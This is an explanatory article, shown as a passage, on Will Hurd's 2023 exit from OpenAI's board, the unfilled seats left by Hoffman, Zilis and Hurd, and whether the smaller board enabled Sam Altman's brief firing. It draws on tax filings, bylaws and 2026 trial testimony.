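# Will Hurd's 2023 Departure from the OpenAI Board and the Shrinking of the Board before Sam Altman's Firing

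## Will Hurd's time on the OpenAI board and why he left

Will Hurd, a former CIA officer and Republican congressman from Texas, sat on OpenAI's board from May 2021 until the middle of 2023, when he left to seek his party's nomination for president. Two other directors, the investor Reid Hoffman and the technology executive Shivon Zilis, had left earlier that year. OpenAI did not replace any of the three, so the board shrank from nine members to six. On 17 November 2023, four of those six removed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned to the job within five days.

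Hurd's departure was a minor news item in July 2023, but it drew new attention after Altman was fired. The day after the firing, Loeber wrote in the essay *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* that people in technology were suddenly asking who was on the board. Loeber also asked why three members had left within a few months without being replaced.

### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with the long-term goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it promised to do for the benefit of humanity. AGI means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at or above human level. OpenAI later added for-profit companies that could take money from investors. The nonprofit kept control of these companies, which built GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

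OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the annual form that US charities file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), describes how OpenAI was controlled in 2023. The nonprofit, OpenAI Inc., wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the operating companies. The nonprofit's board therefore controlled the whole enterprise and could dismiss its chief executive.

OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders to elect its directors, as an ordinary company does. Its directors were its only legal members, and the members elected the directors and approved changes to the governing documents and certain large transactions. An investor with billions of dollars in the for-profit side had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit board, and an empty seat stayed empty until the remaining directors chose someone to fill it.

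The directors had a duty to OpenAI's mission, which OpenAI described to the IRS as building AI that safely benefits humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also told the IRS that it required its subsidiaries to put the charity's purposes ahead of maximising profit for anyone else. Investors and employees could earn money only up to a cap, and the nonprofit was entitled to the rest. The nonprofit that held this power was very small. It reported two employees for 2023 and revenue of about $5.4 million, nearly all of it from contributions.

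Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were both directors and employees of OpenAI in 2023. Hurd was an outside director, meaning that OpenAI did not employ him. The return shows that he worked about three hours a week as a director, without pay.

### What OpenAI wanted from Hurd

Before OpenAI, Hurd worked mostly in government. According to *Dedicated to a better America*, the biography on his website, he earned a computer science degree from Texas A&M University in 2000 and joined the CIA as an undercover officer the same year. He resigned in 2009 to run for Congress, lost a Republican runoff by 700 votes, and joined an advisory firm, where he built up a cybersecurity business. In 2014 he ran again and won Texas's 23rd district, a huge and closely fought seat along the Mexican border. He held it for three terms, until January 2021.

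Hurd says 21 pieces of his legislation became law. His work relevant to OpenAI came in his later terms, when he convened a congressional hearing on AI in February 2018 and coauthored bipartisan legislation setting out a national AI strategy. In December 2020, he described that legislation as his last legislative achievement. After leaving Congress, he joined Allen & Company, an investment bank with many technology clients, and became a trustee of the German Marshall Fund, which promotes cooperation between the United States and Europe.

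OpenAI announced Hurd's appointment to its board on 3 May 2021. OpenAI (2021) argued that reaching its goal "requires expertise in public policy as well as technology", and Hurd had both. Altman praised the combination as rare. Brockman, then the company's chairman and chief technology officer, said that "AI public policy expert" was not exactly a common job title. Hurd called OpenAI a "thoughtful, values-driven company".

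OpenAI's board already had technologists and investors. Hurd brought knowledge of how Congress and the security agencies work, at a time when few legislators had given AI much thought. He was the only director who had been a legislator, and the only one with a policy background until Helen Toner, from a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, joined four months after him.

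### When he left

Hurd declared his presidential candidacy on 22 June 2023. *Former CIA officer Will Hurd launches Republican presidential campaign* (Weissert, 2023) described him as a fierce critic of Donald Trump who hoped to gain ground as a more moderate alternative. On 13 July, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023) noted that he was the third director to leave OpenAI's board that year.

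The party required anyone who wanted to debate to sign a pledge to support whoever won the nomination. Hurd refused to sign, and he did not qualify for the first debate in August. On 9 October he suspended his campaign and endorsed Nikki Haley, another of Trump's rivals.

Accounts disagree about when Hurd gave up the board seat. The Hill's *Hurd says he was ‘freaked out’ by briefing while on OpenAI board*, from January 2024, says he stepped down in June 2023 to run for president. Loeber dates the resignation to 13 July. Hurd's website lists the OpenAI seat among the posts he held after Congress and "before his presidential campaign", which would rule out July.

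OpenAI's tax return gives the best-supported date for Hurd's departure. It lists him as a director through 31 May 2023, three weeks before he launched his campaign and six weeks before the press reported that he had left. Altman signed the return under penalty of perjury in November 2024, after an audit committee of independent directors had reviewed it.

The dates in the return are probably not all exact. It lists Altman and Brockman as directors through 19 November 2023, although the board removed both of them on the 17th. An organisation might also choose the last day of a month for tidiness, so "on or about 31 May" is a fair reading of Hurd's departure date.

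The other dates are easy to explain. The news came out on 13 July, and Loeber, working from archived web pages and older filings a year before OpenAI signed its 2023 return, had little other evidence. The same lag appears with Hoffman and Zilis. The press put their exits in March, but OpenAI's return puts them in February. The Hill was writing more than half a year later and may have dated the resignation to the campaign launch.

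Hurd's website says he entered the race on 1 June, the day after his board term ended according to the return. That looks like a rough date, so it is weak support for the return. The site also uses the first of the month for several other milestones, and it describes the campaign as lasting "a mere 14 weeks". A campaign ending on 9 October would have lasted a little under sixteen weeks if it began on 22 June, and almost nineteen if it began on 1 June.

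The earlier date means that Hurd left the board before he publicly became a candidate, so OpenAI never had a declared presidential candidate as a director. It also means that the board had only six members for about five and a half months before it fired Altman, rather than the four months the July date would suggest.

### Did charity law force him out?

A reader commented under Loeber's timeline that Hurd's departure was "pretty much forced". OpenAI's nonprofit was a 501(c)(3), a type of US tax-exempt charity that may not take part in election campaigns. The commenter took this to mean that Hurd had to leave as soon as he decided to run for office.

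The IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* describes an absolute ban on 501(c)(3) charities taking part, directly or indirectly, in any campaign for or against a candidate for public office. The ban covers donations to campaigns and statements of support made on the charity's behalf. A charity that breaks it can lose its tax exemption and owe excise taxes. The Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(3)s and Campaign Activity* adds that the charity's managers may also owe tax.

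But the ban applies to the organisation, and a director is a separate person. The statute, as quoted in the IRS's *Frequently asked questions about the ban on political campaign intervention*, exempts a charity only if it does not "participate in, or intervene in" a campaign. In a letter to the political parties, the IRS (2008) explained that the prohibition covers charities but not what individuals do in their private capacity. A charity's leaders may therefore speak for themselves about politics.

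The comment overstates what the law required. People run for president in a private capacity, and the IRS's guidance did not require Hurd to resign. He could lawfully have stayed on the board as long as his campaign did not use OpenAI's money, staff or name.

It is much more plausible as a guess about what a sensible candidate would do. A charity can only act through people, so the IRS has to decide when a leader's political act is also the charity's. The Journal of Accountancy describes a university president who endorsed a candidate in a personal column in the alumni newsletter and paid for that part of the newsletter himself. The IRS still held the university responsible, because the newsletter was an official publication. The journal advises leaders who speak for themselves to make clear that they are not speaking for the organisation.

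That rule would have been awkward for Hurd to follow. AI was one of his main subjects as a candidate, and he published a plan for regulating it in September. Voters and reporters would have heard almost anything he said about it as coming from an OpenAI director. OpenAI would have had to be careful too. The IRS (2007) allows a charity to give candidates a forum if it is even-handed. Inviting its own director to speak about AI policy during a primary would have immediately raised the question of whether OpenAI was being even-handed.

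In a more recent case, a charity lost its exemption after examiners found that it had paid expenses connected with its president's own campaign and that someone had used an organisation email to seek votes, according to the IRS's *Determination Letter 202535013* (2025). They also found election mailings and a survey. The examiners objected to the charity's spending and messages, and a director who runs for office but keeps the campaign separate from the charity does not create those problems.

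Enforcement has usually been mild. The IRS reported, in a review of its work since 2004, that fewer than half of the allegations it received led to an examination. It found campaign intervention in over two-thirds of the organisations it did examine, but gave most of them only a warning and proposed to revoke the exemption in only a few egregious cases. So the chance that OpenAI would lose its exemption over Hurd's candidacy was small. But the stakes were unusual because this charity controlled one of the most valuable AI companies in the world, and a board would not lightly accept even a small risk to keep a director who gave it three hours a week.

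Candidates also have reason to be careful. In a letter published by the FEC, the federal election regulator, the IRS asked campaigns to learn the rules so that their contacts with charities do not accidentally endanger a charity's tax exemption. Resigning from the board removes this problem for both the candidate and the charity.

Tax law may not have been Hurd's main consideration. His website lists both his OpenAI seat and his job at Allen & Company among the roles he held "before his presidential campaign." Allen & Company is an investment bank, so no charity rule could have required him to leave it. The site gives no end dates, so this is only suggestive, but he seems to have been freeing up time and removing conflicts of interest before a national campaign. If he had stayed at OpenAI, he would have been helping to govern an AI company while proposing rules for such companies as a candidate.

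OpenAI answered "No" to the question on its 2023 form about whether it had engaged in political campaign activity. This is consistent with Hurd leaving the board before he launched his campaign, but the answer would also have been correct if he had stayed and kept his board role separate from his candidacy.

### Other possible reasons

Hurd said he left to concentrate on politics, and Bloomberg Law and The Hill both connected his exit with his campaign. There is no evidence of another motive. Loeber thought it "a little odd" that three directors should leave a company doing so well. He noted that Hurd had dropped out of the race after three months and did not know what to make of it. The commenter under his essay replied that campaigns are short and brutal and that this one failed, and had seen nothing to suggest that Hurd left the board for another reason.

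Hurd has not behaved like someone who was pushed out or left in protest. His website still calls OpenAI "the world's most important artificial intelligence company" and presents the board seat as a credential. He criticised the way a few people could decide the future of the technology, but he did so after the firing, and The Hill's report of that criticism gives his presidential run as his only reason for leaving. A private disagreement could have left no public trace. But while Hoffman and Zilis had reported conflicts, over investments and a connection with Elon Musk respectively, Hurd had a presidential campaign, which is a sufficient reason to give up almost any part-time post.

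By 9 October, Hurd's reason for leaving no longer applied. His seat was still vacant, and Altman's firing was more than five weeks away. OpenAI's tax return shows no second term for Hurd in 2023.

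## How the board fell from nine directors to six

Hurd's seat was the third to fall vacant in 2023. OpenAI began the year with nine directors, three of whom worked there: Altman as chief executive, Brockman as president and Sutskever as chief scientist. The six outside directors were Hoffman, Zilis, Hurd, Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora. Loeber found ten directors on OpenAI's tax return for 2021. One of them, Holden Karnofsky, who headed a foundation, left that autumn, and Loeber found no changes in 2022.

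The three directors who left before the November firing were all outside directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever stayed, so employees went from a third of the board to half.

| Who left | When, in 2023 | Reason given | Outside directors remaining | Whole board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 1 January | | D'Angelo, Hoffman, Hurd, McCauley, Toner, Zilis | 9 |
| Hoffman | February (tax return); announced 3 March | Conflicts with his AI investments | D'Angelo, Hurd, McCauley, Toner, Zilis | 8 |
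| Zilis | February (tax return); 23 March (Loeber) | None found at the time; in texts released in 2026, Musk's rival AI company | D'Angelo, Hurd, McCauley, Toner | 7 |
| Hurd | 31 May (tax return); reported 13 July | Presidential campaign | D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 6 |

If Hoffman and Zilis both left in February, as OpenAI told the IRS, the board had eight members for less than a month and then seven until the end of May, when it fell to six. That was a small board for a business reportedly worth $80 billion. Marissa Mayer, a former chief executive of Yahoo, wrote in a post quoted in the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* that most companies of OpenAI's size and consequence have 8 to 15 directors.

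### Why Hoffman left

Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, had backed OpenAI since 2015. He announced in an online post on 3 March 2023 that he was leaving the board. Malay Mail (2023) reported that Greylock was funding companies that paid for OpenAI's tools, among them Tome, which generates presentations. In the post, as quoted by the broadcaster NECN, Hoffman wondered whether his seat might appear to lead to "differential economic advancement". He wrote that the board had avoided conflicts so far and that by leaving he could prevent any later problems.

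Hoffman also had a stake in a competitor. He had co-founded Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi. He mentioned Inflection in his announcement too, according to Fortune (2023), and the company had started inside Greylock.

The founding bylaws that OpenAI attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general, offered a way to handle the deals with Greylock's companies. They allowed a contract with a firm in which a director had a financial interest if that interest was known and a majority of the disinterested directors approved the contract in good faith, or if the contract was fair to OpenAI. Neither provision would have helped with Inflection, because a director who co-founded a rival would hear OpenAI's plans whether or not he voted on a contract.

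Albergotti (2023), in *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board*, gave another account of Hoffman's departure, reporting for the news site Semafor that Altman had asked him to leave and was adamant about it. Hoffman played down his part in Inflection, telling people that the company existed largely to help his co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman. Albergotti thought Hoffman had a point, since he did not run Inflection day to day and its failure would not have materially changed his wealth.

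Albergotti relied on unnamed sources and published two days after the firing, while OpenAI's executives were negotiating over Altman's return. Altman did not respond to him, and Hoffman declined to comment. Still, the two accounts are compatible, because the conflict could be real and also be the reason Altman gave for wanting Hoffman gone.

D'Angelo's case makes Albergotti's account more plausible. D'Angelo kept his seat while building Poe, a chat platform that partly relied on OpenAI and partly competed with it, so a conflict of interest was evidently not enough by itself to make a director leave the board. Loeber considered D'Angelo's conflict more direct than Hoffman's and thought D'Angelo should have resigned.

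A reader commenting on Loeber's timeline wrote that Altman "forced" Hoffman out, which goes a little further than Albergotti's report. Altman had one of nine votes, and the founding bylaws required a vote of the members to remove a director. Hoffman could have refused to leave and made Altman seek a majority, but he resigned.

The tax return dates Hoffman's resignation to February, and he announced it in March, but Loeber found a January date on his LinkedIn profile. Hoffman may have agreed to leave in January, formally left in February and told the public in March, though nobody has confirmed that sequence. Albergotti's statement that Altman asked him to leave "in the spring" must be imprecise, since Hoffman had already announced his exit by 3 March.

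### Why Zilis left

Loeber found no stated reason for Zilis's departure in 2023. Better evidence came out in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, accused its leaders of betraying their duty to use the charity's assets for its mission.

Zilis was close to both OpenAI and Musk. She had advised OpenAI since 2016, at first offering ten hours a week without pay, and later worked for Musk's companies. Local News Matters, a San Francisco Bay Area news site, reported her testimony that Altman invited her onto the board and that she joined in 2020. Her testimony helps resolve a discrepancy in Loeber's timeline, where an OpenAI blog post lists her as a director in March 2019 but the tax return for that year does not.

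Shivon Zilis had twins by IVF in 2021, and she and Musk agreed to keep it confidential that he was the father. In July 2022 a media outlet told her it was going to report the story. She testified that she then told Altman and Brockman, and that the board considered whether she should remain a director and decided she could.

Brockman remembered some of this differently. Gold's CNN report, *How a mother of Elon Musk’s children became a key witness*, says he testified that the board let Zilis stay because she had called her relationship with Musk "platonic". In *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), a witness who appears to be Brockman said he first learned of the children from media reports but trusted her to manage any conflict. The difference may be only days, since Zilis spoke up only because a story was coming.

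In either version, Altman and Brockman knew about the children in 2022, and Zilis stayed on the board into 2023. The children alone therefore do not explain her exit, although Loeber noted that commentators had guessed that they did.

In 2023, Musk began building a competing AI company, xAI. Zilis texted a friend that she had to resign because his "effort has become well known". She wrote that once the father of her children was starting a competitor that would recruit from OpenAI, "there is nothing to be done". Hinchliffe (2026) reports in *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* that she was "bummed" to go and called the seat "a nice way to maintain contribution while raising kids".

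These texts are good evidence of her motive because she wrote them to a friend at the time. Her testimony calls for more caution because she has four children with Musk and was a co-plaintiff in his lawsuit until she dropped out before the trial.

OpenAI alleged that Zilis, while still a director, knew of Musk's plans for a competitor before the public did. Zilis testified that once she was on the board she did not discuss her OpenAI work with him. She also voted for Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, which Musk heavily criticised, so it is hard to see her simply as his representative on the board.

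### The limit of seven directors

OpenAI's founding bylaws took effect on 4 January 2016 and allowed between one and seven directors, with the members setting the exact number. The board had already exceeded that limit before Hurd's arrival in May 2021 brought it to nine. Loeber's timeline lists seven directors on the tax return for 2018 and eight on each of the next two returns.

The directors most likely raised the limit. As the only members, they could amend the bylaws without outside approval. They probably did so by 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit arm and had a reason to revise its governing documents. This is an inference from the dates, since the California filing came two years earlier.

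The corporation was to have no members under its certificate of incorporation, signed in December 2015, but the bylaws adopted a month later made every director a member. That arrangement was still in place in 2023.

The original rules set no deadline for filling a vacancy, which existed whenever the board had fewer directors than the authorised number. The members could elect someone for the rest of the term or choose a lower authorised number, and a board of one director was lawful. If the limit of seven had still applied in 2023, the board would have been at its maximum size until Hurd left.

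### Why the seats stayed empty

OpenAI had filled earlier vacancies faster. D'Angelo joined two months after Musk left in 2018, and Toner joined in September 2021, around the time Karnofsky gave up his seat. Loeber asked whether three seats stayed empty in 2023 because a deadlocked board could not agree on new directors.

Reporting over the following days supported that guess. Willison's blog post *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* summarised a New York Times story about conflict inside the board. As he understood it, the directors had been fighting for over a year about various things, including who should replace departed members. The dispute over these seats must have been shorter, because the first of them became vacant in early 2023.

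Several people told Albergotti that Altman had been trying to add directors to the six-member board in the months before the firing. He did not succeed, perhaps because other directors would not accept his candidates. Albergotti did not say whom Altman wanted or who objected.

The voting rules explain how a disagreement could last so long. Under the founding bylaws, electing a new director took a majority of the members at a meeting, and a meeting required a majority of the directors in office. With all six directors present, that meant four votes.

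Each of the six directors had one vote, and nobody had an extra vote to break a tie. If the three employee directors backed one candidate and the three outside directors backed another, neither group could elect its choice. Either group could also stop a vote by staying away, because three directors were too few to hold a meeting. Three directors could not act in writing either, since that required four signatures.

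The existing directors would have stayed in office. The bylaws called for annual elections, but a director served until the members elected a successor or until the director died, resigned or was removed. These rules date from 2016, and the directors may have changed some of them since. But the BBC also describes the 2023 board as deciding by majority, so the basic voting rule probably still applied.

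Hurd's exit made this even split possible. From the end of February until 31 May, the board had three employees and four outside directors, and four votes were enough to elect a new member. If the employee directors had wanted one candidate and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner another, Hurd would have had the deciding vote. It is unknown how he would have voted, or whether the board voted on any candidate in those three months. But it had time to elect someone, since D'Angelo's appointment in 2018 had taken only two months.

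The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz blamed Altman for the deadlock in *OpenAI #12*. By his count, five of the nine original directors were loyal to Altman, even without counting Sutskever. Altman could have used that majority to elect more allies, but he let three of the five leave without replacing them, which Mowshowitz called "a truly epic level of incompetence".

This criticism is strongest in Hoffman's case, if Albergotti is right that Altman wanted Hoffman out. It is weaker for Zilis, who left because of Musk's company, and Hurd, who left because of his presidential campaign. The count of five is also probably too high. It has to include Altman, Brockman and all three directors who left, but Zilis had doubts about Altman's candour, and there is little evidence that Hurd would have voted as Altman wished.

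Altman's best chance to add directors was therefore early in the year, and it was narrower than Mowshowitz suggests. After Zilis left, Altman needed the votes of Brockman, Sutskever and one outside director to elect anyone. He needed the same after Hurd left, but the only remaining outside directors were D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner.

In October 2023 Altman tried to have Toner removed from the board. She had co-written a research paper that contained some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and he objected that this looked bad while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition regulator, was investigating the company. Her removal would have left five directors, three of them employees, and that majority could have broken a deadlock. Bloomberg's account, carried in The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions*, does not present the attempt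 as a way to do so.

To remove Toner, Altman needed a fourth vote from an outside director. Toner was unlikely to vote against herself, which left D'Angelo and McCauley. According to people who spoke to Bloomberg, Altman told some directors that McCauley had said Toner obviously had to go, and McCauley disputed this. An OpenAI spokesperson said the account differed significantly from Altman's recollection.

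Altman could not count on the support of every employee director either. Sutskever's responsibilities at OpenAI shrank that month amid friction with Altman and Brockman, and he later took his concerns to other board members.

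## Did the smaller board make Altman's firing possible?

The smaller board probably did make Altman's firing possible, but mainly because Hoffman and Zilis had left. If Hurd alone had stayed, the four directors who fired Altman would still have had a majority.

### The firing and its reversal

On Friday 17 November 2023, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner voted to remove Altman as chief executive and told him in a video call. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no details. Brockman, who chaired the board, did not know the others would meet. Fortune (2023) noted that this was odd, since a chair usually decides when a board meets. The four also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company.

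Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed a letter asking for Altman and Brockman back, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in the company, offered to hire both men and anyone who wanted to follow them. Sutskever gave a sworn deposition for Musk's lawsuit on 1 October 2025, and a reader posted it online as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. He said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He recalled executives telling the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner answering that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. He also recalled a weekend call about merging with Anthropic, a rival AI company whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He was very unhappy about the idea and found the other three directors "a lot more supportive".

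The majority of four lasted three days. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that on 20 November Sutskever expressed deep regret for his part and signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. He later testified that he signed it to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman got his job back later that week. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

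### The case that Altman's conduct caused it

Toner and McCauley say that Altman lost his job because the directors could no longer believe him. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) summarises Toner's first long interview about the firing, which she gave in May 2024. She said that for years Altman had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. By her account, the board learned about ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. She said the directors took so long to act because Altman could always explain such things away.

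Jurors in Musk's lawsuit watched video depositions from both women in May 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Toner described a pattern of behaviour with "no one single cause", involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Some of her examples concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a panel that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review risky models before release. She testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the panel's approval, Local News Matters reported. In November 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a review, and Altman told the directors that it did not need one.

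McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them. She had also heard that others at OpenAI were copying his dishonesty.

Two senior employees had similar complaints. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he thought Altman should be fired.

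These two accounts overlap. Sutskever got most or all of the memo's screenshots from Murati, and he did not check her stories with the other people in them. He now admits that he knew only second-hand whether Altman supported a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, and he does not know whether the model went through one. Altman rejects the general charge. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he answered "I believe so" when Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims were about what OpenAI's leaders had done with a charity, so the verdict did not settle whether the directors were right to fire Altman.

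The law firm WilmerHale had looked at the firing more directly, in a review commissioned by two of the new directors who joined after Altman's return. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale's lawyers examined 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, according to *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024). They concluded that a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the directors had led to the firing, and that worries about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances had not. This is consistent with Toner's examples if the directors were bothered more by being misled about safety reviews than by any danger from the models.

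WilmerHale found that the board had "broad discretion" to fire Altman and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Gerut took the summary to mean that the board should not have fired him, which goes further than WilmerHale's wording. If the decision was discretionary, different directors could reasonably have kept Altman after looking at the same conduct, so it matters who was on the board.

### The case that the empty seats caused it

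The day after the firing, Loeber argued that it would have been less likely if Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd, "or even just one of them", had still been directors, or if suitable people had replaced them. He thought the firing was almost predictable once the board had lost a third of its members and half of those who remained had conflicts of interest. The conflicts he had in mind were D'Angelo's chat platform and Toner and McCauley's work advising the same AI governance organisation. He expected Toner and McCauley to vote together, and two allied votes carry more weight on a board of six than on a board of nine.

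Loeber acknowledged that he did not yet know why the directors had acted. Much better evidence for his view came almost two years later, in Sutskever's deposition. Sutskever confirmed a Wall Street Journal report, read to him by a lawyer for OpenAI, that he had been waiting for the "board dynamics" to allow Altman's replacement. He said he had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after "a sequence of rapid departures from the board". He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but before the departures it was "not feasible".

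Sutskever gave the same estimate of a year in live testimony, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). So by November 2022, when the board still had all nine members, he was already thinking about removing Altman.

Sutskever's testimony is hard to dismiss because he was under oath and had been one of the four directors who fired Altman. It also does not flatter him, because it makes the firing look like something he had waited for. But he could not remember who had left the board or why, so his testimony is weak evidence of how much any single departure mattered.

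His account helps explain why years of complaints had led to nothing. If Toner is right about ChatGPT, the nine directors of November 2022 had a serious grievance and still kept Altman. Over the following year, seats emptied, but senior executives also brought their concerns to the board, and Altman tried to have Toner removed. Toner said the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him by then, and that the attempt further damaged their trust in him. The departures help explain how the four directors who wanted Altman out because of his conduct had enough votes to remove him.

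### Counting the votes

Suppose that firing the chief executive took a majority of all the directors. The BBC described the rule this way, and so did David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Musk, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Suppose also that Altman and Brockman would have voted against the firing, and that each of the three departed directors would have done the same if still on the board.

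| Who had stayed | Size of the board | Votes needed | Result with the same four in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the actual board) | 6 | 4 | Passes, 4 to 2 |
| One of Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd | 7 | 4 | Passes, 4 to 3 |
| Two of them | 8 | 5 | Fails, 4 to 4 |
| All three | 9 | 5 | Fails, 4 to 5 |

Firing Altman required four votes with or without Hurd on the board. Loeber's "even just one of them" is therefore wrong as arithmetic, because blocking the firing would have taken two more opponents.

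By late March at the latest, well before Hurd left, Hoffman and Zilis had both gone, and the four directors who eventually fired Altman held a majority on the seven-member board. They did not fire him until November, so the empty seats alone cannot explain the timing. One reason for the delay may be that the four had not yet discussed their views of Altman with one another. Sutskever testified that he had not often dealt with Toner or McCauley in 2023 before he spoke to Toner about Altman's management.

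OpenAI has since changed the rule. Shopifreaks reports that since October 2025, firing the chief executive has required the votes of two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors. A similar rule would not have protected Altman in 2023, because all three outside directors voted against him.

### What the count leaves out

The firing needed all four votes, so an extra director might have stopped it by talking one of the four round. Sutskever seems to have been the easiest to persuade. He changed sides within days of the vote, and he said in his deposition that he had at one point expressed support for removing Toner, because he thought her paper criticising OpenAI was close to "obviously inappropriate".

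If Sutskever had backed Altman from the start, the six directors would have split three against three and Altman would have kept his job. Hurd's departure therefore meant that the outside directors could not fire Altman unless an employee director joined them, an effect the table does not show.

Secrecy would also have been harder with more directors. Sutskever sent his memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, using a form of disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". If Hurd, also an outside director, had stayed, the others would have had to tell him about the plan or work around him, and either could have led to a leak. Altman might then have rallied the staff and Microsoft before the vote instead of after it.

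The rules on notice support the same conclusion. OpenAI's founding bylaws let any two directors call a special meeting, but every director had to receive at least 48 hours' notice by phone or electronic message. Brockman evidently received none. However, the bylaws also let a majority of directors remove a colleague without notice or cause by signing a written consent. Four of the six directors could have removed Altman and Brockman from the board this way, then met to dismiss Altman as chief executive without having to notify anyone else.

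It is unclear whether the four did it this way, or whether those rules still applied. If the rules did apply, Hurd's presence would have complicated the firing, since the four would have had to give him notice of the meeting too. On a board of eight, four directors would have been too few to remove anyone by signature or to hold a meeting.

Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". In his memo, he suggested people the directors might want to talk to, but he did not recall discussing this with the other directors. WilmerHale found that the board had not realised how much the firing would destabilise OpenAI and had not let Altman respond to its concerns. Some witnesses at the trial blamed bad legal advice, but experts who spoke to the legal news service Law360 thought poor governance was the more likely cause, according to Atkins (2026).

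Loeber's argument is more convincing about the board's deliberations than as a vote count. Hoffman was an experienced investor, and Hurd had worked in the CIA and in Congress. Either might have asked who had checked the memo or how the staff would react, even if he agreed that Altman should go. Either one could have delayed the firing or led the board to handle it better, though this is a guess, since neither was on the board by then.

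### How the three might have voted

The table is based on the assumption that all three would have backed Altman, which is doubtful for Zilis. She considered him a friend, but she testified that several incidents during her time on the board made her concerned about his candour, according to Local News Matters. One was a proposal for a large energy deal with Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company that had not shown it could produce power at scale. Altman and Brockman both had a financial interest in Helion. Zilis called the proposal "super out of left field" and said it gave her a bad feeling in the pit of her stomach.

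That does not mean Zilis wanted to fire Altman. He and Brockman had disclosed their interests in Helion and did not vote on the deal, which is how directors are supposed to handle a conflict of interest. Zilis also gave this testimony years later, in a lawsuit brought by Musk, the father of her children. She could hardly have stayed on the board until November 2023 while Musk was building a competitor. But if she had stayed and joined the four directors who fired Altman, they would have had five votes, a majority even on the full board of nine.

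Hoffman seems the most likely of the three to have supported Altman. He said at a Wired conference in December 2023 that he still had no idea why the board had fired Altman, according to IBTimes UK's *Former OpenAI Director Says He Is Still Unsure*. He therefore probably would have voted against the firing, at least without hearing much more. But if he had still been an outside director, he might have received Sutskever's memo. He may also have held a grudge, since Albergotti reported that he was privately unhappy about Altman asking him to leave.

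Nobody knows how Hurd would have voted. A person can want strict rules for AI and still see no reason to fire the head of an AI company, so Hurd's concern about the risks of AI does not justify the guess by commenters on internet forums that he would have been less willing to defend Altman.

Sutskever's testimony is slightly better evidence. On a board of nine, he needed five directors who were not obviously friendly with Altman, and he, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner made only four. If he went through the names and decided he could not get a majority, he must have put Hurd on Altman's side, along with Hoffman and Zilis. But he may never have counted that carefully. He may also have misjudged Zilis, and could just as easily have misjudged Hurd.

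## What Hurd said about the crisis and about AI rules

Hurd seems to have made no public comment on the firing in November 2023, although an OpenAI representative reportedly asked him to be present during the crisis. In a January 2024 op-ed for Politico Magazine, he argued that the crisis showed that a few people at a company should not be left to govern AGI. But the rules he proposed in the op-ed were almost the same as those he had proposed as a candidate two months before the firing.

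### The January 2024 op-ed

Hurd wrote that only one briefing in more than twenty years of national security work had "freaked" him out, until a briefing at OpenAI did the same. It was about GPT-4, which he considered a first step towards AGI. The Hill calls it the system "now known as GPT4", which suggests that Hurd heard about it before it had its public name, and so before OpenAI released it in March 2023.

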